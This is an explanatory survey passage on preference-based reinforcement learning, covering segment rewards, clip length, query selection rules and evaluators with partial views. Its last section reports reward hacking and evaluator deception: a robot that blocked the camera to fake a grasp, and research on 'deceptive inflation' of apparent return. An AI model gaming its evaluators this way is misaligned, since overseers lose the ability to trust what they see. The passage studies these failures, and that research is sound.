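Sometimes the learner has only a segment's total reward and must divide it among the steps. The same problem arises without an evaluator, in tasks that give their reward only at the end. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to predict the final return at every step, and uses the change in the prediction as that step's reward. Suppose a game gives a reward of 10 for reaching a treasure on the fifth step, and the predictions after each step are 2, 8, 8, 8 and 10. Starting from zero, the rewards are 2, 6, 0, 0 and 2. If the agent picked up a key on the second step, it receives most of the reward then rather than when it reaches the treasure.

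As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains, these rewards always sum to the last prediction, because the intermediate predictions cancel as in potential-based shaping. The total is therefore right if the last prediction is accurate. How well the total is divided among the steps also depends on whether the network recognises which events change the likely outcome.

Early and colleagues' results show that a network can predict total return accurately without dividing it correctly among the steps. They trained one model to predict returns, then calculated rewards from the changes in its predictions. On the key task, this model had the lowest error in total return of any they tested, 0.36. But its error on individual rewards was 0.010, almost the same as the 0.011 of the network without memory, while their best model's was 0.001. RUDDER may divide returns better, because it trains the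 predictions at every step as well as at the end.

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, consider an agent that receives one total reward for each segment, or "bag". They train per-step rewards to add up to each total and prove that the optimal policies stay the same if the rewards do so. Every episode then keeps its original return, provided that the segments cover it without gaps or overlaps. *RREDCoT* (2026) imposes the same condition when it redistributes reward over parts of a language model's reasoning. The guarantee holds for every division that reproduces all the totals, so it does not show which one an agent will learn from fastest.

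The simplest method is to divide the judgement evenly among the steps. According to *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), this amounts to penalising differences between the rewards of individual steps, so a decisive step cannot receive much more reward than the others. The paper's method relaxes this penalty by predicting the return from random subsets of steps instead of from one step at a time.

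Tang and colleagues' network instead predicts each step's reward from the steps before and after it in the segment, and also learns to predict the next state. This assumes that the surrounding steps show how much each step contributed. They compared it with both earlier approaches on segments of 25 to 200 steps, with gaps or overlaps of up to 10 steps, so the theorem's conditions did not strictly hold. On the four-legged Ant, their method averaged a return of 5,122, against 369 for the even split and 2,272 for the method with random subsets. On Hopper, the even split averaged 3,353 and their method 3,500, so on some tasks a more careful division adds little. The simulator supplied exact totals in all these tests. A human evaluator would have to score the segments, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compare segments more consistently than they score them.

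## How long the segments should be

A segment can be as short as one transition or as long as a whole episode. With longer segments, each answer covers more behaviour, but people take longer to judge them, and the learner has to divide each judgement among more steps. The best length depends on the kind of answer the evaluator gives and on what limits the amount of feedback.

### Clip length and human time

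Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. They chose a length based on how long people took to compare clips. With short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, so even shorter clips would have saved little time. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which lasted one to two seconds.

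As a simplified example, suppose that comparing two clips takes at least 3 seconds, and that comparing clips longer than 1.5 seconds takes as long as watching them one after the other.

| Clip length | Time per comparison | Comparisons per hour | Footage judged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (1/15 second) | 3 seconds | 1,200 | under 3 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 60 minutes |
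| 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 | 60 minutes |

Lengthening the clips to as much as 1.5 seconds lets the evaluator judge more behaviour without giving fewer answers. If they are longer than that, she gives fewer answers and judges no more behaviour in total.

Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons of single frames in the robotics tasks. With the same 700 answers, the results were much worse than with clips, and the researchers estimated that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well. A scripted teacher gave the answers, so human confusion cannot explain the difference. Each pair of clips covered 30 to 120 steps of behaviour, compared with two for a pair of frames.

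A short clip may also lack the context a person needs to judge it. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. They told contractors to treat a clip as average play if it began after the agent had died. Longer clips provide more context, but the evaluator has to weigh good moments against bad ones. For a robot arm reaching for a target, contractors were told to rank a clip where the arm stayed at a medium distance above one where it was near for a while and far for a while.

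### Thumbs up or down for each part of an episode

One can also keep the amount of behaviour fixed and vary only the number of segments. Du and colleagues analysed an evaluator who watches every episode in full and gives each segment a thumbs up or down. Each episode has H steps and is cut into m segments of equal length, so increasing m gives more ratings of the same footage. As in their rating model described earlier, the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward.

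Du and colleagues measured performance by cumulative regret, the total reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with following the optimal policy from the start. (This is unrelated to the regret preference model.) After each episode, their algorithm fits a reward to all the ratings so far. It then adds random noise to the estimate, with more noise where there is less data, and follows the best policy for the resulting reward. The noise makes the agent try behaviour whose reward is still uncertain.

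They proved that the cumulative regret grows roughly with √K, multiplied by the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m)

and by further terms that depend less strongly on H, m and the number of states and actions. Here r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With H = 20 and r_max = 1, the exponential factor is:

| Segments per episode (m) | Steps per segment | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 |
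| 2 | 10 | 148 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 |

The factor comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Its slope at a total of x is 1/(e^x + e^−x + 2). Suppose one policy earns 1 per step and another earns 0.95. If the evaluator rates whole episodes, their totals are 20 and 19. She gives the better policy a thumbs down about once in 500 million episodes and the worse one about once in 180 million, so in practice she always approves of both. If each episode is split into four equal segments, the totals per segment are 5 and 4.75, and she gives a thumbs down about once in 149 ratings for the better policy and once in 117 for the worse one. A few tens of thousands of ratings can reveal that difference.

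The information in one rating is proportional to the slope, so the error in an estimate is proportional to one over the square root of the slope. At a total of 20, one over the square root of the slope is about e^10, or 22,026, which is the factor in the table.

Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential cost in the worst case. In their example, the agent makes one choice at the start of the episode. The best action leads to a state that pays r_max on every step, and the other actions lead to one that pays slightly less. All segments have totals close to the maximum, where the logistic function is flattest. With enough episodes, the cumulative regret of any algorithm is at least roughly

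exp(H · r_max / 2m) · √m · √K

multiplied by a term for the number of states and actions. The exponent can be smaller than the one shown by an arbitrarily small fraction.

The √m in this formula means that shorter segments are not always better. Suppose an evaluator must distinguish a policy that earns 0.05 per step over 20 steps from one that earns nothing. If she rates whole episodes, she gives the better policy a thumbs up 73% of the time and the other 50%. If she rates every step separately, the chances are 51.2% and 50%. The better policy then averages 0.25 more thumbs up per episode, but the count varies by about two by chance. One rating of the whole episode is therefore more informative than 20 ratings of single steps.

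The product exp(H · r_max / 2m) · √m is smallest when H · r_max / m, the largest possible total reward for a segment, is about 1. This model measures reward relative to the evaluator's randomness, so r_max describes how strongly a single step can sway her. Short segments are therefore best if one step is usually enough for a clear verdict, and longer segments are better if she can't judge reliably from a single step.

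In simulations with nine states and 100-step episodes, regret grew very rapidly as Du and colleagues reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1. With r_max = 0.5, as in these tests, the exponential factor rises from 3.5 to about 72 billion over that range. The ratings came from a program that followed the logistic model exactly.

The flat part of the curve is a problem only if the evaluator approves of anything with a positive total, however good the agent has become, and people may not rate this way. MacGlashan and colleagues observed evaluators raising their standards as the agent improved. Such evaluators will keep giving mixed ratings, but a reward model that assumes a fixed standard will then be fitted incorrectly. Comparisons are also less affected by the flat part, because they depend on the difference between two totals. Comparing two excellent segments can be informative if their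 totals differ by 1, even if both are near 20.

### Scores instead of thumbs

The number of segments, m, hardly matters if the evaluator reports each segment's total reward. Du and colleagues proved that an algorithm can then achieve a cumulative regret proportional to √(HK), with m appearing only inside a logarithm. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on H, K and m by more than logarithmic factors.

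Dividing an episode into more segments gives an agent more numbers, but it doesn't make the estimate of the episode's total reward more precise. The agent needs accurate totals for whole episodes because it chooses between policies by comparing their expected returns. In Du and colleagues' model, every step's reward contains independent random noise. If the noise on each step has a variance of 1, one report on a 20-step episode has a variance of 20. Four reports on five steps each have a variance of 5, so their sum also has a variance of 20.

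Human scores probably have a different kind of error. If a person's score is off by about the same amount however long the segment is, the sum of four segment scores has four times the variance of a single score. Scoring the whole episode once would then give a better estimate of its total.

The theorem is about how much data learning needs, and its algorithm is too slow for all but tiny problems. Du and colleagues tested it with three states and 1,000 episodes. The regret was almost the same for small numbers of segments and slightly lower for large ones. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a neural network that divided each total evenly among the steps did badly on the four-legged Ant. Practical methods still have to solve credit assignment, and longer segments can make that harder.

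### Equal and unequal cuts

These results cover small problems in which the learner can store a separate reward for every state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, from October 2026, extends them to large or continuous sets of states, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The exponential factor remains when the feedback is thumbs up or down, and the number of segments still hardly matters when the feedback is a total.

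The paper also considers an algorithm that decides where to cut each episode after seeing what happened in it. It could, for example, make short segments where the agent did something unusual and long ones elsewhere. In the regret bound for this algorithm, each segment of ℓ steps contributes one over the slope of the logistic function at its largest possible total:

exp(ℓ · r_max) + exp(−ℓ · r_max) + 2

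This grows so fast with ℓ that the longest segment dominates the total. With r_max = 1, four segments of five steps contribute about 600. Segments of 4, 4, 4 and 8 steps cover the same episode and contribute about 3,150, almost all of it from the last one. The contents of the segments affect the bound only through logarithmic factors, so segments of equal length give the best guarantee.

Well-chosen cuts may still help. The paper gives no matching lower bound for unequal segments, and a different analysis might find a benefit. The model also assumes that people can judge any stretch of behaviour equally well. Du and colleagues themselves suggest cutting a driving record into manoeuvres such as crossing an intersection, reversing and parking, which last different lengths of time. A person may find a complete parking manoeuvre much easier to judge than a segment containing the second half of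 one manoeuvre and the first half of the next.

### Guessing what happens next

So far, the evaluator has judged only what happens in the segment. Knox and colleagues found in their delivery game that people also consider where the segment leaves the agent. Their expectations about what happens from there may be wrong, and *SP3O* includes this error in its analysis of segment length.

In each round of training, the current policy produces a batch of trajectories, and the algorithm cuts them into segments of L steps and pairs the segments at random. Several evaluators compare each pair. The algorithm uses the share who prefer the first segment, rather than a reward model, to calculate the difference in value between the two. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse one less likely, in proportion to this difference. It limits how much the policy can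 change before the next round of comparisons.

In this model, the evaluator judges a segment by

rewards of the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L−1) · Q̂

where γ also discounts the rewards inside the segment. Q̂ is her estimate of what the current policy will collect from the last step onward. She needs to predict only the policy that she is watching, which is easier than knowing the optimal one, as the regret preference model requires. If her estimates are right, comparisons of segments point the policy in the same direction as comparisons of whole trajectories would. If they are off by up to ν, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

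(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Here N is the total number of steps the evaluator sees before each update. The first term grows with L because longer segments mean fewer of them, which makes the average noisier. The second term shrinks with L because the evaluator sees more of what happens and guesses only about a more distant, more heavily discounted future.

The table gives the bound for γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a policy's value can be at most 10, and the evaluator may be wrong by half of that.

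| Segment length | Bound for N = 1,000 | Bound for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 34 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The best length is about 21 steps with the smaller amount of footage and 34 with the larger. More footage reduces the influence of chance but does not correct the evaluator's wrong expectations, so it helps to use some of the extra footage to make the segments longer.

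A bound of 3.4 on a scale of 0 to 10 is too loose for choosing a length in a real task. The bound also leaves out the noise in the evaluator's choices, which causes the exponential factor in Du and colleagues' results. The argument also depends on discounting, because without it a wrong guess about the future would do as much harm after 100 steps as after one.

The prediction about the budget held in a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The test used lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, with results averaged over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget. But the test does not show that wrong expectations were the cause. The scripted evaluator used the rewards that the agent later collected, which a person watching the clip could not know. Its estimates were therefore affected by luck, but not by the misunderstandings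 that people might have.

### Limits on answers and limits on footage

*SP3O* and Du and colleagues' analysis of thumbs-up-or-down feedback both find a disadvantage to long segments, but *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) finds an advantage. Its agents learn from several teachers with conflicting aims, using a separate reward model for each teacher. In the experiment on segment length, one scripted teacher favored a simulated robot running fast and the other favored it saving energy. Each teacher compared segments of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving.

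Adikari and colleagues suggest that longer segments may have provided more context, but the scripted teachers only added up rewards, so they needed no context to answer correctly. A simpler explanation is that all three lengths had the same number of queries, so teachers judged more steps when the segments were longer. With 300 queries, a teacher judges 30,000 steps if the segments have 50 steps, and only 600 if they have one. (The paper gives the budget as 300 queries per teacher in one place and 300 per feedback session in another, but the ratio is the same either way.) The short segments may have led early because they made credit assignment easier. When single steps are compared, it is clear which step earned the judgement.

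The studies reach different conclusions about length largely because they hold different things constant:

| | Held constant | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, single-frame test | Number of comparisons | Clips of 15 to 60 steps |
| Adikari and colleagues | Number of comparisons | 50 steps, by the end of training |
| Du and colleagues, thumbs up or down | Steps judged | Short segments, if rewards are large |
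| Du and colleagues, totals | Steps judged | Length hardly mattered |
| *SP3O* | Steps judged | Medium lengths, longer with a larger budget |

If Adikari and colleagues had limited the number of steps instead, the teachers could have answered 50 times as many single-step queries as queries about 50-step segments, and the result might have been different. Taranovic and colleagues kept the number of labelled steps about equal in their tests of PAWS, and policies that relied on single-step advantages did much worse as the compared segments grew longer.

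When people give the feedback, their time is usually the limit. Very short clips all take about the same time to judge, so a time limit works like a limit on the number of answers, and longer clips are better. Once judging time grows in proportion to length, a time limit works like a limit on total footage, and making clips even longer needs another justification. Christiano and colleagues chose clips near the length where judging time starts to grow this way. That length will differ between tasks and has to be measured with real evaluators. In a small test of the method by Adikari and colleagues, two co-authors each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips in less than 30 minutes, or under nine seconds per answer, but the test did not include other lengths.

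The best length in *SP3O*'s formula changes little if each answer also takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose the evaluator has enough time to watch 1,000 steps, and each comparison takes an extra 40 steps' worth of time for understanding the situation and pressing a key. The best length then rises only from 21 to 24. With more than 20 steps in each segment, the evaluator already spends at least half her time watching.

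### The case for whole trajectories

One reason to use segments longer than those easiest to judge is that a short segment can end before the consequences of the behavior it shows appear. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One segment ends just before the car crashes. In the other, the car starts in the same danger but escapes with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, although most people would prefer the second. If both segments continued until the danger was over, the first would include the crash, and its partial return would fall below the other's.

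*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories for a related reason. Its experiments simulate human answers, which should resemble the answers people would give. For short segments, that favors regret, which predicts people's choices better than partial return does. But regret takes an extreme amount of computation for tasks such as traffic control or insulin dosing.

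Comparing whole trajectories avoids the problem. If two trajectories have the same start and end states, and each action has only one possible outcome, then partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict the same preference. For example, two complete walks through the corridor from cell 1 to the goal might have returns of 97 and 95. Their regrets are 0 and 2, and no reward can follow the goal, so all three models give a difference of 2 and a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the better walk. A program can then use the sum of rewards without assuming that people ignore everything outside a segment.

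This argument is good when the answers are simulated, but weaker when they come from real people. People can judge short segments by whatever standard they like, and the learner can use a preference model that allows for it. Whole trajectories also have a drawback, which the paper acknowledges: the learner has to find the steps responsible for a preference among many more candidates. An episode in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, so even if a person could quickly compare two of them, the learner would have to work out which of more than 11,000 steps explained her answer.

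The robotics experiments in *SP3O* suggest that whole trajectories become less useful as episodes get longer. They compare the paper's segment method, using segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with three methods that learn from whole trajectories without a reward model. On a simulated swimming robot, as episodes got longer, the segment method's average reward per step rose, while that of the other three methods fell. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the segment method improved or held steady, but so did at least one of the others. With the longest episodes, at least one of the three segment lengths beat every whole-trajectory method on all three robots.

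The segment method and two of the whole-trajectory methods showed the evaluator the same number of steps, which favours short segments. With episodes of 1,000 steps, those two methods received 45 comparisons per update and the third received 25, while the segment method received 2,250 when it used 20-step segments. The scripted evaluator answered each of these 50 times to estimate the probability, and training took 100 updates, so one training run used more than 11 million answers, far more than people could provide. The advantage of short segments in this test therefore applies mainly where answers are available in very large numbers, for example from a program or another AI system.

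## Which segments to show the evaluator

An agent that has stored 100 episodes of 1,000 steps has about 95,000 possible 50-step segments, which form more than four billion pairs. A person might compare a few hundred of them, so the learner needs a rule for choosing pairs. The choice affects how much it learns from each answer and whether the evaluator can answer at all.

### Rules for choosing pairs

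The simplest rule, uniform sampling, draws pairs at random. Other rules start with a larger random pool, often ten times as many pairs as the evaluator will see, and keep the most promising ones.

Disagreement sampling uses several reward models trained on the same answers, with different starting values or different resamples of the data. Each model predicts the probability P that the evaluator will prefer the first segment. The rule keeps the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance. Entropy sampling needs only one model and keeps the pairs with the highest value of

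H = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

Entropy is largest at P = 0.5, where the model cannot predict the answer. Entropy sampling and disagreement sampling treat known ties differently. If three models have all learned that two segments are equally good, each gives P = 0.5. The entropy is at its maximum of 0.69, which favors picking the pair, but the variance between models is zero, which does not. If the models instead give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is about 0.11 and disagreement sampling is likely to pick the pair.

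Coverage sampling selects pairs by their states and does not use the predicted answers. It joins the states of both segments into one list of numbers, treats each pair as a point in space, and picks points one by one so that no pair in the pool is far from a chosen one. Hybrid sampling first filters the pool by disagreement or entropy, then applies coverage sampling to the pairs that remain.

| Rule | Extra computing | Assumption |
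|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | Useful pairs are common enough to turn up by chance |
| Disagreement | Several reward models, each run on the whole pool | The models differ where another answer would help |
| Entropy | One reward model, run on the whole pool | An unpredictable answer is an informative one |
| Coverage | Distances between pairs in the pool | Pairs with different states give different information |
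| Hybrid | Predictions for the pool, then distances | The most uncertain pairs include near-duplicates |

None of these rules estimates how much an answer would improve the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling but called it a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have chosen queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, but they left that to later work.

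### Conflicting results

Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with random queries, using 700 scripted answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. On some tasks, the agent performed worse with disagreement sampling than with random queries.

In their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues found the opposite on a simulated four-legged robot, Quadruped. With 2,000 queries and ten runs per rule, disagreement and entropy led to higher returns than the other rules. Coverage was no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. Adikari and colleagues compared only entropy and uniform sampling, on a simulated running robot with two teachers. Entropy did slightly better with both teachers, but lengthening the segments made more difference.

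Lee and colleagues also counted how often a teacher declared ties when allowed to. The rules based on uncertainty produced more ties than the others, yet the agents still earned higher returns. A tie between two segments that the model could not rank may therefore be more useful than a clear preference that the model could already predict. But this depends on the evaluator being able to declare a tie, because if she has to pick a winner, her answer to the same query is close to random.

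### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, argue that disagreement sampling tends to select pairs that people cannot distinguish. They assume that each reward model estimates a segment's return with an independent, normally distributed error, and that the standard deviation c of this error is the same for all segments. If the true returns of two segments differ by Δ, the variance of the models' predictions is approximately

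variance ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t)

where t = √(1 + πc²/4) and μ = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/t)) is the average predicted probability. The product μ(1 − μ) is largest when μ = 0.5, so the variance is highest when the two returns are equal and falls as they move apart. The table gives the variance for c = 1, along with the chance that an evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the worse segment.

| Difference in return | Variance of predictions | Chance of a wrong answer |
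|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | a coin flip |
| 1 | 0.055 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.038 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.011 | 2% |

Disagreement sampling ranks the first row highest, even though the evaluator's answer there is pure chance. Mu and colleagues confirmed that human labellers' choices matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank.

A constant c is a strong assumption, because reward models are usually less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. An unfamiliar pair with c = 3 whose returns differ by 2 has a variance of about 0.14, more than twice that of a familiar exact tie with c = 1. Disagreement sampling can therefore pick the unfamiliar pair first, even though it has a fairly clear winner. The method is most likely to waste queries on ties when the models are about equally accurate everywhere, which may partly explain why its results vary so much between tasks.

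### Choosing clearer pairs

S-EPOA's remedy is to compare behaviours that differ visibly. Before asking for any feedback, it trains one policy to perform many skills. The policy receives an extra input z, which selects the skill, and earns a reward of

log q(s|z) − log p(s)

Here q(s|z) estimates how often skill z visits state s, and p(s) is how often the agent visits that state overall. The reward is high for states that are typical of one skill and rare otherwise, so the skills come to look different from one another.

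A second network then estimates R(z), the return of each skill under the current reward model. For two segments from skills z₀ and z₁, the method calculates

score = (1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) × (1 + variance of predictions)

and chooses the pairs with the highest scores. It scales both the difference and the variance to run from 0 to 1. A pair with the maximum variance but no difference between skills scores 2, while a pair with half that variance and a difference of 0.8 scores 2.7.

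In the tests, a scripted teacher answered at random if the returns of the two full trajectories differed by less than a set fraction of the recent average. With the fraction at 30%, the teacher could distinguish 48% of the method's queries on Cheetah and 46% on Walker, compared with 33% and 24% under disagreement sampling. On two Quadruped tasks, the share was only two or three percentage points higher than under disagreement sampling. This teacher suits the method because its errors depend on the returns of full trajectories, which R(z) estimates.

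S-EPOA also learned faster than competing methods from a teacher that made no mistakes, so clearer queries cannot be the only reason for its success. Pretraining on skills improved results significantly with both the new rule and disagreement sampling. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's more varied behaviour.

An offline learner has only a fixed set of recordings, so it can't produce new skills. For this case, *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns which recorded segments people can tell apart. The evaluator may skip a query if she sees no clear difference. A network turns each segment into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of two segments apart if the evaluator could compare them, and closer together if she skipped the query.

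This training is prone to overfitting when there are few answers, and it doesn't use the information about which segment won. The method therefore also trains on pairs of answered queries. For each pair, it moves the two winners closer together and the two losers closer together, and it moves each winner away from the other query's loser. A hundred answers give 4,950 pairs of queries.

To choose new queries, CLARIFY looks at how often the evaluator could compare past pairs at each distance. For each distance, it takes the share of pairs she could compare and the share she couldn't. It subtracts the second from the first, setting negative results to zero, and also divides the first by the second. It then rescales the differences and the ratios so that each set sums to 1, and averages the two values for each distance. If she could compare 80% of the pairs that were far apart, 60% of those at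 a medium distance and 40% of those close together, the averages would be about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| Distance | Difference | Ratio | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.6 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Close | 0 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The learner then discards candidate pairs at random, with a distant pair about 13 times as likely to be kept as a close one. From the remaining pairs, it picks those on which the reward models disagree most.

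Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with OPRL, an earlier offline method that selects queries by disagreement alone. Their scripted teacher skipped pairs of segments with similar returns. On four tasks, it could answer 47% to 76% of CLARIFY's queries but only 13% to 32% of OPRL's. It could answer 36% to 50% of the queries for a standard reward model without disagreement sampling, so disagreement favoured unclear pairs, as the S-EPOA proposition predicts. CLARIFY's success rate averaged 58% over seven robot-arm tasks, compared with 46% for OPRL.

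OPRL beat the standard model on all nine tasks in the main benchmark, despite getting fewer usable answers. That fits the result on Quadruped, where queries chosen for uncertainty were more useful even though many ended in ties. It is hard to judge how much the choice of queries helped OPRL, because it also averages several reward models, and the paper gives the standard model a success rate of 14% on a dial-turning task in one table and about 50% or more in another.

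Choosing pairs for clarity alone also works poorly. When the researchers chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They think the chosen queries were too similar to one another. Another possible reason is that the reward model could already predict the answers to the easiest queries.

In a small test, human labellers gave 100 answers in each of three runs on a walking task. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries, and their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. The agents' average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL.

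### Asking throughout training

The timing of queries also matters. Agents generally did poorly when Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training. This test produced the Pong agent that rallied endlessly without scoring.

The exact schedule seems less important. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of queries each time the number of training steps doubled. Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising rates with the same total number of queries, and found no large differences in most environments.

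PEBBLE and its successors keep querying the evaluator during training, but they draw the queries from the agent's stored experience, so the evaluator may have to judge clips of things the agent no longer does. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal in one corner. The agent received only eight comparisons, each between two five-step segments. Uniform and disagreement sampling typically chose segments from places that the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned considerably faster when the queries came from its latest movements.

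Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Suppose that on the states and actions the current policy visits, the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average, and the estimated action values are off by a further α because the learner has not finished computing them. Then the average error in the action values, compared with those under the true reward, is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

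With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and α = 0, the bound is 1. It does not depend on reward errors for other behaviour, so the reward model can be badly wrong there without affecting the estimate. But the bound applies only to actions that the policy already takes, and to improve, an agent also has to judge actions that it rarely tries.

QPA draws random pairs of segments from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Half of the experience used to train the policy also comes from these trajectories. QPA uses a single reward model, which saves computing. With 100 scripted answers on a walking task, it reached an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for training on the true reward.

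QPA differs from PEBBLE in several ways, but changing only the source of PEBBLE's queries also improved its performance considerably on three tasks. To explore more widely, the researchers tried taking 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole store, and performance on locomotion tasks fell. They argue that old experience contains highly rewarded behaviour only by chance, so searching it wastes feedback.

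Recent trajectories come from nearly the same policy, so they are likely to resemble one another, and people may find them hard to compare. These tests could not reveal that problem, because Hu and colleagues' scripted teacher calculated exact returns and never confused two similar clips, as S-EPOA's results suggest a person would. An evaluator might therefore need pairs that are both recent and visibly different, which neither method was designed to provide.

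Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, do not have this problem because their queries already come from the current policy.

### More training data from each answer

A learner can also reuse the answers it has. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) cuts shorter pieces out of segments that the evaluator has already compared and keeps her answer for the pieces. In its locomotion and robot-arm tasks, the original segments have 60 steps. The method picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, then a random starting point in each segment. The two pieces must be the same length because the model compares sums of rewards. A single answer can produce 1,441 different pairs this way.

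This assumes that the evaluator would give the same answer for slightly shorter or shifted clips. That is reasonable for steady walking, but not if she preferred a segment because the robot reached its goal in the last few steps, which the cut may remove. Any mistake in her answer also carries over to every clip.

SURF's other source of data is the reward model, which predicts answers for pairs that nobody has judged. If it gives an answer a probability above 0.99 (0.999 on some tasks), training treats that answer as the evaluator's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 means that the predicted returns differ by about 4.6. The evaluator judges the pairs that the reward model is unsure about, and the reward model labels the easy ones. Its labels add no new information about what the evaluator wants, and training on a confident error reinforces that error. On a walking task,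 lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse.

Park and colleagues added both techniques to PEBBLE. On a window-opening task, the result matched training on the true reward with 400 scripted answers, whereas PEBBLE alone needed 2,500. On the walking task, with 100 answers, each technique helped on its own, and using both worked best. QPA uses the cropping but not the model's own labels, and takes 20 pairs of pieces from each answer. S-EPOA uses both techniques and performed much worse without them. So these newer selection rules owe part of their success to reusing answers.

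### Ties when rewards are rare

In many games, most short clips contain no points. When both clips in a pair have none, a scripted teacher has to call a tie, and a person may have no basis for choosing. Suppose that each step has an independent 2% chance of earning a point. Two random frames would both have no points 96% of the time, but two 25-step clips would both have none only 36% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that ties were fairly common in Atari games with sparse rewards, but never made up a large majority of the answers, because the evaluators compared clips instead of single frames. They also noted that ties still give the reward model significant information if they are not too common.

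Rare rewards are a particular problem for entropy sampling. Once a model has correctly learned that two uneventful clips are equally good, it predicts P = 0.5 for them, which gives the maximum entropy. Entropy sampling will keep selecting such pairs even though another tie would add almost no information. Disagreement sampling stops selecting them once the reward models agree that the clips are tied. The Quadruped experiments could not show this difference, because that task gives reward on nearly every step.

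## When the evaluator sees less than the agent

Choosing better pairs cannot help if the clips leave out what the evaluator needs to see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Evaluators were sometimes fooled and rewarded it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

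In the robot hand case, the camera hid part of the state, and a second camera would help. An evaluator can also know too little because she sees a clip without what came before or after it, or because she lacks the time or skill to check what she sees. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted mathematical proof. The evaluator may have every line of it and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

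### Apparent and true return

Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that sees the whole state and an evaluator who sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. From the observations she forms a belief, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might have produced them. She then judges the behaviour by its average return under that belief:

apparent return = Σ (probability she gives a sequence) × (return of that sequence)

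The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they depend on apparent returns, meaning the returns as they appear to her, instead of true ones. The usual learner assumes that she saw everything, so it treats apparent returns as true. If a given state always produces the same observation and she gives unlimited answers, the policy that scores best under the learned reward is the one with the highest average apparent return.

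For each sequence, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's episodes, this gives

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The main theorem follows from this equation. Suppose a showy policy has the highest apparent return, but a good policy has the highest true return. Then the showy policy must have more overestimation than the good policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a policy raises its apparent return and causes more overestimation, and "overjustification" when a policy reduces underestimation but earns a lower true return.

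Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. In their example, a PhD student meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to discuss next steps, but instead spends the whole hour going through the work in detail. The advisor learns more about the work, but the student gets no advice.

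Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result quantitatively. For example, if the showy policy's true return is 3 lower, the error in its evaluation must be at least 3 more favourable.

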